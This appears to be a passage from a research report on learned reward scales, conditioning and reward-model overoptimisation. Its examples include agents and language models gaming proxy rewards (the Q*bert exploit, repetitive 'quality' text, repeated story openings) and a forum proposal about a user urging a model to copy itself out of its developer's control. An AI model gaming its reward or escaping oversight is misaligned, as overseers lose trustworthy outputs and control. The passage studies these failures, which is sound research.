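Every test so far has assumed that each response has one right verdict. Luo and colleagues warn that a single score often reflects the majority's preferences. The highest score can also go to something that is nobody's first choice.

Suppose that half of all users are nervous beginners who want gentle feedback on their writing, and the other half are professionals who want it blunt. Their personal scores for three styles of feedback are:

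| Style | Beginners | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 4 | 0 |
| Balanced | 3 | 3 |
| Blunt | 0 | 4 |

If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, beginners prefer balanced to gentle feedback 27% of the time and professionals do so 95% of the time. Together, they choose balanced over gentle 61% of the time. By symmetry, they also choose balanced over blunt 61% of the time and gentle over blunt 50% of the time. A reward model can reproduce all three percentages exactly by giving balanced feedback a score of 0.45 and the other two a score of 0, even though neither group likes balanced feedback best. The pooled data contain no cycles, and nothing in them shows that there are two groups.

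A request for a 9 then has no good answer, because beginners would want gentler feedback than they have ever had and professionals would want blunter feedback. If beginners made up 80% of users, the model would rank gentle feedback first, and pushing the model further would give professionals feedback even further from what they want.

Averaging over many raters cancels out their real differences as well as their mistakes. To tell the two apart, developers need repeated judgements from the same people. A careless rater disagrees with the majority at random, whereas a rater with different tastes disagrees in the same direction each time. Developers could then give each group of raters with similar tastes its own score. The five-example method of Luo and colleagues is a step towards this, although they tested it on attributes such as humour, not on real individuals' tastes.

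Disagreement extends beyond matters of taste. Li and colleagues compared their AI judge's ratings of how evil 200 responses were with human ratings, and the correlation was only 0.60. Judges from two other AI developers agreed with theirs about equally well. Some of the traits in the OpenAI experiment are also disputable. One is a preference for "distributed voice" over hierarchy, which an army officer might not consider an improvement. In another example from that experiment, a user who is about to stop taking a sedative says they don't need a doctor and asks for some calm films. The trait-trained model warns of seizures before suggesting any. Most doctors would approve, but the user might not. Jagadeesh and colleagues say their traits are a starting point and that society should decide which values AI systems ought to have.

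### Moving together and moving further

Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary rise together. The first principal component would explain most of the variation in the two, and a researcher could predict either from the other fairly well. But we wouldn't expect growth hormone to increase a child's vocabulary, and vocabulary keeps growing long after people stop getting taller.

Correlations between good traits have the same two limitations. They don't show that changing one trait changes the others, though training experiments can, and they describe only the measured range. The OpenAI experiment shares the second limitation because it compared only one amount of trait data, 5%, with none. At 20%, the gains could continue, or the model could start refusing so often that its other improvements no longer mattered.

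To test whether the scale extends, researchers would need to push a model in steps and measure each trait separately at every step. They could collect responses graded separately for accuracy, clarity, depth and tact, and set aside the best tenth. They would then learn a single scale from the rest and push a model along it, first to the level of the best remaining examples and then beyond. Raters who didn't know which step a response came from would grade each trait, using tests hard enough to leave room for improvement. The researchers would count refusals separately and report results for each group of raters.

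If the scale extends beyond the training range, all four traits should keep rising and reach the level of the responses the researchers set aside. If the traits only moved together within that range, some will stall or fall while the learned score keeps rising.

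## Does a learned scale hold above the best training examples?

Researchers have run simpler versions of this test. They train a model on poor or middling examples, push it further up the learned scale, and compare the result with better examples or with a true score that the model never saw. Many of these experiments use video games and simulated robots because a program can then calculate the true score.

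### Learning from bad players

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, wanted to train an agent that could beat the demonstrators it learned from, even if they were all bad. The usual method inferred a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour was close to ideal, so an agent that maximised this reward ended up about as good as the demonstrator. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

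T-REX trains a neural network to give a reward to each moment of a run, then adds up the rewards to get the run's total. The network learns from pairs of runs, using the same Bradley-Terry penalty as reward models but with run totals in place of response scores. The penalty is small when the better run has a much higher total.

The researchers had only a dozen or so runs for most tasks, so they cut the runs into short clips and, in each pair of clips, labelled the one from the better run as better. This gave them thousands of comparisons, though some of the labels are wrong because a good run can have a bad stretch.

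The total reward can be higher than any total in the data because the network rewards each moment separately. A clumsy robot that lurches forward for one second in ten earns a reward for that second. A robot that moved forward all the time would earn it every second, so its total would be about ten times as high, even though each moment would resemble ones in the training data. Like Cunningham's model, the method relies on quality adding up from parts.

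In the first set of experiments, three simulated robots had to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Brown and colleagues trained an agent with the true reward, recorded runs throughout its training, and gave T-REX only the worst ones. For two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the hardest setting used only the worst nine. They trained five networks on different random pairs and averaged their rewards, so that one network's mistakes would matter less. They also added a fixed penalty for using a lot of force in the joints. The penalty alone doesn't make a robot move forward, but it means people supplied part of the definition of a good run.

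The HalfCheetah and Hopper robots did better than the best demonstration in every setting. The third robot, Ant, did worse than its demonstrator when T-REX learned from the worst 40 runs, and the reward learned for Ant tracked the true reward less closely.

The researchers then tested the method on eight Atari games, with a single network and no added penalty. They used 12 demonstrations for each game, and hid the on-screen score and number of lives so that the network couldn't read them. The last column of the table shows whether the learned reward kept tracking the true score when the play was better than in any demonstration.

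| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Learned reward above the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | accurate |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | poor |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | poor |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | poor |

The paper's main claim is that T-REX often performs more than twice as well as the best demonstration. It did so in four of the eight games, but scored zero in Hero. Each score comes from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse.

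T-REX's largest gain, in Q*bert, is the least relevant to whether a learned scale extends. The agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration although its learned reward was poor. It had found a repeatable way to score that no demonstration showed, by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear win or loss, and the agent improved only by losing by less. An agent can therefore do better than its examples without having learned the right scale. Five other games, with gains of 1.2 to 7 times, are good evidence that the scale held above the best demonstrations.

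T-REX also tolerated some mistakes in the rankings. When online workers watched pairs of videos and picked the better player, they were right between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX trained on their choices still beat the demonstrator on five of the eight games.

### When beating the examples is easy

A follow-up by three of the same researchers helps to explain why bad players were good teachers. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that an agent will beat the average demonstration if

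best possible result − average demonstration > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here e is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation, d measures how differently the trained agent and an ideal agent behave, and γ, a number below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.99, an error of 0.01 makes the right side 2, even if d is zero. The guarantee then covers only demonstrators who fall more than 2 points short of the best possible result.

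So a learned reward that is accurate enough to improve on a beginner can be too inaccurate to improve on an expert. The Atari demonstrations left a lot of room for improvement, since the best one in Breakout scored 32. A developer who asks for a 9 when the data contain excellent 7s may have much less room, depending on how much better than those 7s an output can be.

The condition also depends on errors in situations that no demonstration reached, and nobody can measure those errors from the demonstrations. So although the condition must hold for the method to work, developers can't use it to check a reward in advance.

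### Rewards that latch on to the wrong feature

The same follow-up proves that ten comparisons would remove 99.9% of the possible rewards if each comparison cut the possibilities at random. But real comparisons aren't random, and some possible rewards remain after any number of them.

In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of learning to get the coin. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses this example to introduce reward confusion, in which a reward learned from preferences depends on something that merely accompanies success. More comparisons from the same levels wouldn't help, however many were added, but even one level with the coin on the left would.

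Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that it got worse when the data contained distracting features, when some stated preferences were wrong, and when the learner could see only part of the situation. Agents that maximised a mistaken reward moved into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

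All three conditions are common when people grade text. Long answers and confident answers come with distracting features, graders make mistakes, and a reward model is given an answer but not whether it helped. Brown and colleagues could hide the score in a corner of the screen, but nobody can hide every feature of an essay that correlates with its quality.

### Asking for more than the data contain

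T-REX trains an agent to raise a learned score, whereas a Decision Transformer is given a target score when it is used. It is trained to predict a player's next action from the current situation and the score the player went on to earn from that point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as close to copying actions, with the desired result as an extra input, and warns that the model inherits the limits of its data.

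Requesting a score works well within the range of the training data. In Pong and with two simulated robots, the *Decision Transformer* almost perfectly matched the scores requested. In Seaquest it exceeded the best recorded score, which is less typical of such methods. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance can follow the requested score up to about the best in the data, then drop sharply if the request goes higher. A model's reliability depended on both the data and the design of the network.

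Yet *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that people generally ask a Decision Transformer for a score higher than is theoretically possible, and so higher than any in its training data, to steer it towards better play. This can work if the network responds to an impossible request as it would to the highest score in its training data, just as a model might respond to a request for a 9 as if it were for a 7. The result is then as good as the best of the data, but no better. With a different network, the same request may produce something much worse than a 7.

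Three problems limit what conditioning can do. One is that the data must already contain high-scoring examples, which is the coverage condition from the opening section. The condition comes from *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* by Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022). A request for a higher score than the best run's can't meet it, because the data contains no run that scored that high.

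Another problem is luck, as with the gamblers' records in the opening section. Suppose a sure bet pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. A model asked for 10 will gamble and earn 1 on average, although it would have taken the sure bet if asked for 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore says the method succeeds only when chance plays almost no part or when the request matches what the best strategy would earn. If no strategy can meet the request, it might be that neither condition holds.

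The third problem is combining the good parts of different examples, which researchers call stitching. One essay might open well and end badly, and another might do the reverse. A model that could stitch would write an essay that opens and ends well. But each essay has only one overall grade, which doesn't show which part was good. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes a simple case where requesting a high score does lead the model to switch from a poor run to a better one. It also reports that the model had little ability to choose a better action than any in the data, while methods that adjusted actions towards a higher estimated value could do so. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives a case in which Decision Transformers can't stitch even when chance plays no part.

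T-REX can combine good moments from different runs because it learns a reward for each moment and then searches for behavior with a high total reward. The same search can also exploit errors in the learned reward.

### Quality tags on text

Developers can condition language models in the same way. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model grade documents from 1 to 5 based on writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. They converted the overall grade into one of five tags, from "low" to "high", and put the tag at the start of the document. They then continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter model on a general mixture of text in which some of the mathematics and code carried tags. Finally, they tested the model with each tag in turn.

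| Tag in the prompt | Average of eight tests | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.8 | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| low | 46.6 | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 |
| medium-low | 50.4 | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 |
| medium | 52.2 | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| medium-high | 53.1 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| high | 51.7 | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 |

Most of the tags gave better results than no tag, so they clearly carried information. "Medium-high" gave the best average, though the difference between the top two tags is small enough that it might be chance. "High" was clearly the best only in school mathematics, and it lowered the model's score by 5 points in competition mathematics and nearly 8 in programming.

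Results from a second model, which continued its training on tagged code alone, may point to the problem. This model did best on both programming tests with the "medium-low" tag. Only about 3.5% of its training documents had earned the top grade, and these tended to follow templates and a narrow style. On one of the tests, MBPP, the model wrote programs about 60% longer with the "high" tag than with "medium-low". It also tried more often to use software libraries that weren't available, which caused 11.7% of all programs to fail with "high" and 4.1% with "medium-low".

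On MBPP, the general model scored 21.8 with the "high" tag, compared with 49.6 without a tag. With the "high" tag, it used the wrong function name 58% of the time, choosing descriptive names such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" where the test expected "find_Volume". When the name was right, its programs were slightly more likely to work than those written without a tag. Professional programmers do prefer descriptive names, so the model had learned a real feature of good code, but one unrelated to solving these problems.

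Cui and colleagues then changed the test to supply the name. The score with "high" rose to 59.4, compared with 52.1 without a tag and 61.5 with "low". Both tags therefore helped on this test, but "low" helped more than "high". The researchers acknowledge that their grading criteria, which they wrote for general text, may not distinguish conventional code from good code.

Two other results are more encouraging for learning a scale. In mathematics, training on only the top grade eventually made the model worse, while including lower-grade documents, each with its tag, kept improving it, so bad examples are useful if they are labelled as bad. The researchers also replaced the tags with written critiques such as "Flawless accuracy and deep expertise", which raised the average from 53.1 to 55.7. This fits the idea that a request in words gives a model more information than a grade. However, they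 tried 50 critiques on the tests and kept the best, which leaves more room for luck than choosing among five tags.

All of these requests were within the training range. A 9 would correspond to a tag above "high", which no document had. Since the highest tag in training was often not the best one, there is little reason to expect an even higher tag to do better.

### From four stars to five

In *Learning Extrapolative Sequence Transformations from Markov Chains*, Hager, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on restaurant and shop reviews with two, three or four stars. They tried to rewrite reviews to deserve one star or five, ratings outside the training range.

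The researchers began with a search in which a program hides random words in a review, a language model fills the gaps, and the program tends to keep changes that improve the score. After hundreds of rounds, the review may be much more positive or negative than at the start. A second model then learns to turn the first version into the best version in one step. The researchers judged the results with a separate scorer trained on reviews with any number of stars.

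In one step, the second model produced a one-star or five-star review 73.4% of the time. The search did so 80.9% of the time, but it took 496 rounds and reduced the text's fluency more. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 61.0%.

This is real extrapolation by the first scorer, which had never seen a five-star review. It is weaker evidence of extrapolation by the language models, which had very likely read rave reviews during pretraining. Hager and colleagues remark that a chat model would find the task trivially easy for this reason. Star ratings are also a simple scale, since a writer can often turn a four-star review into a five-star one without a new idea, by replacing "good" with "wonderful". Finally, another learned scorer judged the results, rather than people.

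The same researchers got a more surprising result when they tried to make a human protein more stable. They represented the protein as a string of 83 amino acids. Lower values on their scale mean greater stability, and they removed every example below −4 from the training data. The table shows how many of the new proteins scored as more stable than any in the training data.

| Method | Below −5 | Below −6 | Below −7 |
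|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 27.0% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| Model trained on the search | 74.8% | 61.6% | 46.4% |

Here the model went much further than the search it had learned from, and the search didn't catch up even when the researchers ran it ten times as long. A program calculated the stability of the proteins, so laboratory tests might give different results. But unlike the reviews, these proteins were beyond anything the training data had shown to be possible.

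A small example from the same work suggests how this can happen. The task is to find the highest-scoring string of 16 zeros and ones, where a one in the second half raises the score and a one in the first half lowers it. After 10,000 random steps, the best string had a score of 244.7. The researchers trained a small network on only the steps that had improved the score, then applied it repeatedly to a string of zeros, which reached the highest possible score, 314.2, in fewer than five steps. The network could learn which digits helped and change them all together.

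That works because each digit has the same effect whatever the others are. But in an essay, a joke that improves one draft can ruin another.

### Better than the players without knowing better chess

The chess model of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues sometimes beat every player in its data when run at a low temperature. It did this by a kind of majority vote, not by extending a scale. If 40% of players find the best move in some position and the others spread their choices over six bad moves, the model will play the best move every time. Each player finds it less than half the time, so the model is better than all of them.

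If 60% of players fall into the same trap, though, the model will fall into it every time. At best, it plays like someone who always makes the most popular move. Such play can be much stronger than that of any one player, but it never includes a strong move that hardly anyone considers, which is what a chess player would mean by a 9.

### Strong models with weak teachers

Weak labels create a related problem. When people can't judge a model's work reliably, their grades will contain mistakes, and a model could learn the mistakes along with the standard. The research paper *Weak to strong generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, studies this by using a small model as the teacher of a large one. The small model first learns a task from correct labels and then labels new examples. The large model trains on these flawed labels. The researchers measure how much the large model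 recovers of what it would have learned from correct ones:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts:

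- On 22 language tasks, including ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training that encouraged a student to trust its own confident answers. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80%.
- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest teachers and more than 40% from teachers close to their own size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share.
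- On predicting which of two responses people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

The last task matters most for a scale of goodness, because it is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent this comparison naturally or prominently. That would be a problem for the hopeful view that they have a concept of quality that a few labels can pick out. When the researchers first trained the models on the conversations without ratings, the share recovered rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, which suggests that part of the difficulty is bringing the concept out.

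People's preferences are also hard to predict even with good labels. The accuracies the researchers plot for this task stay between about 60% and 72%. So much disagreement or noise in the verdicts leaves a student less of a pattern to recover.

None of this shows a student going beyond the best examples. The students met the same kinds of questions in training and in testing, and the ceiling was their performance when trained on correct answers. They overcame wrong labels, which is a different problem from missing labels. Burns and colleagues add that their results may be too optimistic. Future models will probably predict human judgements very well, including the mistakes, so they may copy their teachers' errors more easily. Pretraining text may also have contained versions of many of the tasks.

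To check this second concern, the researchers used an old image classifier to teach models that had learned about images without labels. These students still recovered 40% to 60% of the gap, so strong students don't need to have seen the task in advance.

### How far each experiment went

The experiments differ in what they extended and in how simple the true scale was.

| Experiment | What went beyond the data | How far | True scale |
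|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, five Atari games | Game score | 1.2 to 7 times the best demonstration | Points that add up |
| Rewritten reviews | Star rating | One star beyond a range of two to four | Strength of feeling |
| Redesigned proteins | Stability | At least 3 units beyond a range of 14, in 46% of cases | One physical quantity |
| Quality tags | Nothing | The top tag was often not the best | Mixture of five qualities |
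| Chess model | Playing strength | Above every player in the data | Winning games, but through fewer blunders |
| Weak teachers, language tasks | Accuracy of the labels | Often over half of the gap, with large students | Right or wrong |
| Weak teachers, preferences | Accuracy of the labels | About a tenth of the gap | People's overall verdicts |

The first three rows are the clearest cases of extrapolation, and in each the true scale was a single quantity that a program could estimate. The two experiments closest to testing general quality, the tags and the preferences, had the weakest results. They suggest that models have trouble learning general quality even within the range of the data, and an error there will usually grow outside it. They don't prove that models can't extrapolate general quality, because neither experiment pushed a model past the best examples.

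It also matters whether researchers can check the learned reward against an independent measure. Brown and colleagues could tell that the reward for Hero had failed because the game has its own score. If they had been training a model to write essays, with only the learned reward to judge by, they might have mistaken the failure for progress.

### Widening the training range

If a learned scale becomes less reliable further from the data, developers can try to shorten that distance. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former researcher on neural networks, compares the training data to an island. For a network that has learned to recognise forks with three to five tines, a similar fork of a new design is near the shore. A fork with six tines is in a bay, because it resembles the familiar examples in most ways but has more tines than any of them. A wooden fork with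 two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is out at sea.

Asking a model for a 9 on a familiar topic stays close to its training examples, because only the level of quality is new. According to the post, training a model as a chatbot and hoping that it will make good decisions about running the world goes far beyond those examples.

The post proposes adding a small proportion of training examples about rare but important decisions. In one example, a user argues persuasively that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control. Developers would also vary the details and setting of each decision, so that the model learns which features don't matter. Similarly, a CoinRun level with the coin on the left teaches the agent that the coin's position doesn't matter.

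For quality, the most useful examples to add may be ones that go too far. In the earlier example of answer length, detecting the bend from answers of 300 words or fewer took about 150 grades at each of three lengths. With only ten grades each for answers of 100 and 300 words, adding a single grade for a 1,000-word answer would almost certainly reveal the bend.

The post warns that extra training can also backfire if it conflicts with everything else a model has learned. Its example is a model trained to seek power ruthlessly and then, as a last step, to conclude that it is a helpful assistant. A model that reasons well might decide that the last step was a mistake. A few training examples that discourage flattery could fail in the same way if graders reward flattery in the rest of the data.

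It is also much easier to widen the range of examples with worse answers than with better ones. Developers can produce overlong or grovelling answers whenever they like. To extend the range upwards, they need somebody to write a better answer than any in the data, perhaps a group of experts with a week to spend on it. If the experts wrote answers that rated an 8, a 9 would be only one step above the best examples, but a model would still have no example of a 9 to learn from.

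## What happens when a learned score is maximised

Developers usually use best-of-n or reinforcement learning to get the highest score they can, rather than a particular score. The search doesn't stop by itself when higher scores no longer mean higher quality. How much developers gain depends on how high the score can go before that happens, and on whether better reward models let it go higher.

### A large model in place of people

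To find that point, researchers have to measure true quality repeatedly as the pressure increases. Collecting enough human judgements would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its output, the "gold" score, as true quality.

A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same instructions, and the gold model labelled the response it scored higher in each pair as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labelled pairs. They then used each small model as the proxy, optimised the language model for high proxy scores, and measured the gold scores of its responses. Because the labels always matched the gold scores, labelling errors can't explain any gap between the proxy and gold scores.

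They expressed the pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of samples:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Two simple curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In the best-of-n curve, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve then bends down. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. Its predictions remained accurate when they tested it on up to 60,000.

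The table gives an example with α = 1 and β = 0.25. A gold score of 0 is the original model's average, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it. The last column assumes that the proxy score rises in a straight line, as the real proxy scores roughly did, by 1.2 for each unit of d.

| Samples | d | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
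| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.92 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.80 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 | 4.80 |

Four samples give nearly two thirds of the largest possible gain in the gold score. The gold score peaks at d = 2, with about 147 samples, and declines slowly after that. At d = 4, with about 24 million samples, the chosen response is no better on average than the first one the model would have written, although its proxy score is twice what it was at d = 2.

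For reinforcement learning, the curve falls more gently, and the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d of its peak, compared with twice for best-of-n. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same d doesn't mean the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.

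### Why the curve turns down

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two kinds of Goodhart failure. They attribute the difference between the proxy's slope and α to regressional Goodhart, in which part of a high score is luck. In the table, that difference is 0.2, so at d = 2 luck accounts for 0.4 of the 1.4 gap between proxy and gold, and the β term accounts for the other 1.0. At d = 4, luck accounts for 0.8 of the gap and the β term for 4.0.

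The researchers attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because luck alone could not make the gold score fall. β also shrank steadily as the proxy reward models grew, which fits this explanation if larger models stay accurate on less familiar responses. However, this is an interpretation of a fitted curve, and the researchers didn't identify which features of the responses caused the proxies' errors.

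### What moves the peak

The best-of-n peak is at d = α/(2β), and its height is α²/(4β). In the example, a second proxy with half the β would peak at d = 4 instead of d = 2, and its peak would be twice as high, at 2. By d = 4, the first proxy has lost all its gains.

Larger proxies did move the peak in this way. Both best-of-n coefficients changed roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, so each tenfold increase in size changed them about as much as the one before. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy, and only β changed.

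More data also helped, but the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Aouad and colleagues, who later measured the slow growth with data, also found it when they added random noise that flipped about a third of the labels.

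Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model didn't seem to find the proxy's errors sooner. The larger model gained less because it started from a higher score. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold score a model reached at a given KL divergence. The penalty acted like stopping the training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

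Developers can also replace the reward model between rounds of optimisation. If they collect new comparisons of the improved model's responses and train a new proxy on them, the next round starts from responses like those the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues calculate the expected effect, assuming that α and β stay the same in each round and that the distances add up. Splitting a total distance d into k rounds would then add βd log k to the final gold score. Stopping each of four rounds when the gold score peaks would give four times the gain of one round.

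They expect this to hold only up to some number of rounds. According to a survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues, later work by Wolf and colleagues found that the gains diminish from round to round. Each round also requires somebody to judge the improved responses correctly. In the experiment this is always possible, however good the responses become, because the gold model defines what is correct, but a real developer may have to rely on people who can no longer tell which of two improved responses is better.

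### The far end of a learned score

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, continuing well past the peak in the gold score. The proxy model had 70 million parameters and the gold model had 7 billion. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score began to collapse after a few thousand steps.

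One instruction was to give an example of a company that gives back to the community. The trained model's answer included the words "compliance and ensure quality and quality and quality and ensure quality". The proxy scored the answer 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. The scores are on different scales, so the gap of 8 means nothing in itself, but the proxy was clearly wrong.

A sensible answer about a responsible company might contain the words "quality", "integrity" and "compliance". A small reward model could easily learn to favour them, and this would do little harm among ordinary answers, which use each word once or twice. But the search found text made almost entirely of these words. That failure is easy to notice, but somewhere between the peak and this text, the answers must have been getting worse while still looking reasonable.

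### Reward models that disagree

If several reward models learn from the same comparisons, they should agree about familiar responses and may disagree about strange ones. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used this to hold the search back. They trained five proxies on identical data, with different random starting points and a different order of examples, and combined their scores in three ways:

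- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus λ times the variance, so that disagreement costs points

Suppose all five proxies give response A a 3, while response B gets one 9 and four 2s. The averages are 3 and 3.4, so one proxy's high score is enough to make the first method pick B. The lowest scores are 3 and 2, so the second method picks A. The variance of B's scores is 7.84. With λ at 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-n, B's score falls to about −0.5, and the third method also picks A.

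For best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score never started to fall with either of the two cautious methods. With clean labels, all three methods improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy. When the researchers deliberately made 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human graders, the improvement was up to about 75%, but the gold score did start to fall with the plain average. The cautious methods still helped when the proxies were nearly as large as the language model, so they provide a benefit that size alone doesn't.

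In reinforcement learning, they reduced the downturn without eliminating it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a strength of 0.01, prevented it without noticeably reducing the gains. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which also reduced the gains.

Yang and colleagues estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. They work out how much the model's weights could change while still fitting the training data, and how much a response's score would change as a result. They then subtract a penalty for that uncertainty from the score. In best-of-n, the gold score fell at large numbers of samples when the ordinary proxy picked the response, and the penalty helped considerably. They didn't test it on the kind of reinforcement learning run that produced the repeated "quality".

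Both approaches depend on errors showing up as disagreement or uncertainty, but proxies that share a mistake will agree, as in the earlier example of answer length. Yang and colleagues mention work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which the members of an ensemble were over-optimised together. A flat curve up to 12,500 samples, where d is 2.9, is therefore reassuring only for that range, and there could still be a downturn beyond it.

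### Larger judges and judges that reason

The proxies of 2022 were tiny by current standards and produced a number directly. Many newer reward models are generative, meaning they are language models that write out a verdict, sometimes after a passage of reasoning. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested such models on creative writing.

The researchers' gold model had 32 billion parameters and learned from Reddit users' votes on short stories. They used it to label pairs of stories, then trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels. Some judges reasoned before answering, while others answered at once. To train a language model with a judge, the researchers repeatedly had it write two new stories for each prompt, and each update made the judge's choice more probable relative to the other story. They then used the gold model's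 verdicts to give the results Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

Among judges that answered at once, larger ones led to much higher peak ratings. A language model with 4 billion parameters peaked at 1,488 when trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion judge. On the usual Elo scale, the model trained with the largest judge would beat the one trained with the smallest in about 79% of comparisons. All three peaks came in the last 40 of about 460 training steps, so these runs show at most the start of a downturn. In separate runs, weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model to a fiftieth of its strength raised the peak rating from under 400 to 1,122.

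The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on pairs of human-written stories, but they usually trained worse writers. The writers' ratings peaked higher with the judges that answered at once in seven of eight matched settings. Ratings also fell further between their peak and the end of training with the reasoning judges, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. Some of this fall may be chance, because the peak is the highest of 47 noisy measurements, but that applies to both kinds of judge.

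In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the language model's rating rose to 803, then fell to 501 by the end. With an untrained version of the same judge, a model finished at 542. With reasoning judges, ratings also peaked sooner for larger language models. Under the same 4-billion-parameter judge, the peak came near the end of the run for the two smallest language models, but around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter model and around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier finding about model size, because Gao and colleagues measured distance in KL divergence, not steps.

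A judge's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would train a writer. One reasoning judge that agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of test pairs trained a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. The test pairs were stories written by people, but during training the judge compared stories by a model that kept changing.

The comparison doesn't prove that reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model answers without reasoning, so it may share errors with the non-reasoning judges. When another large model compared the two sets of stories, it preferred those from the non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

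So the downturn still occurs, but with larger judges it comes later in optimisation, and in some of the newer experiments the researchers stopped before reaching it. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that methods with no separate reward model deteriorate similarly, sometimes before finishing one pass through their data.

### The gold score is a model too

The gold score in these experiments comes from another learned model. If that model shares a mistake with the proxy, both scores can rise while the responses get worse, and the experiment records an improvement.

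Gao and colleagues give an example in which the gold model, which stands in for true quality, scores a wrong answer above the right one. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the best-of-n answer was a sponge. With 100, it was a tornado that "stirs up winds full of sharp debris", which had a much higher proxy score and a lower gold score. With 30,000, it was a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold score was 0.48 for the sponge and 0.55 for the pothole.

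In the creative-writing experiment, the gold model also failed to penalise repetition that a reader would notice immediately. At the peak of one highly rated run, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The gold model compares one pair of stories at a time, so it can't account for how often an opening recurs across the whole set.

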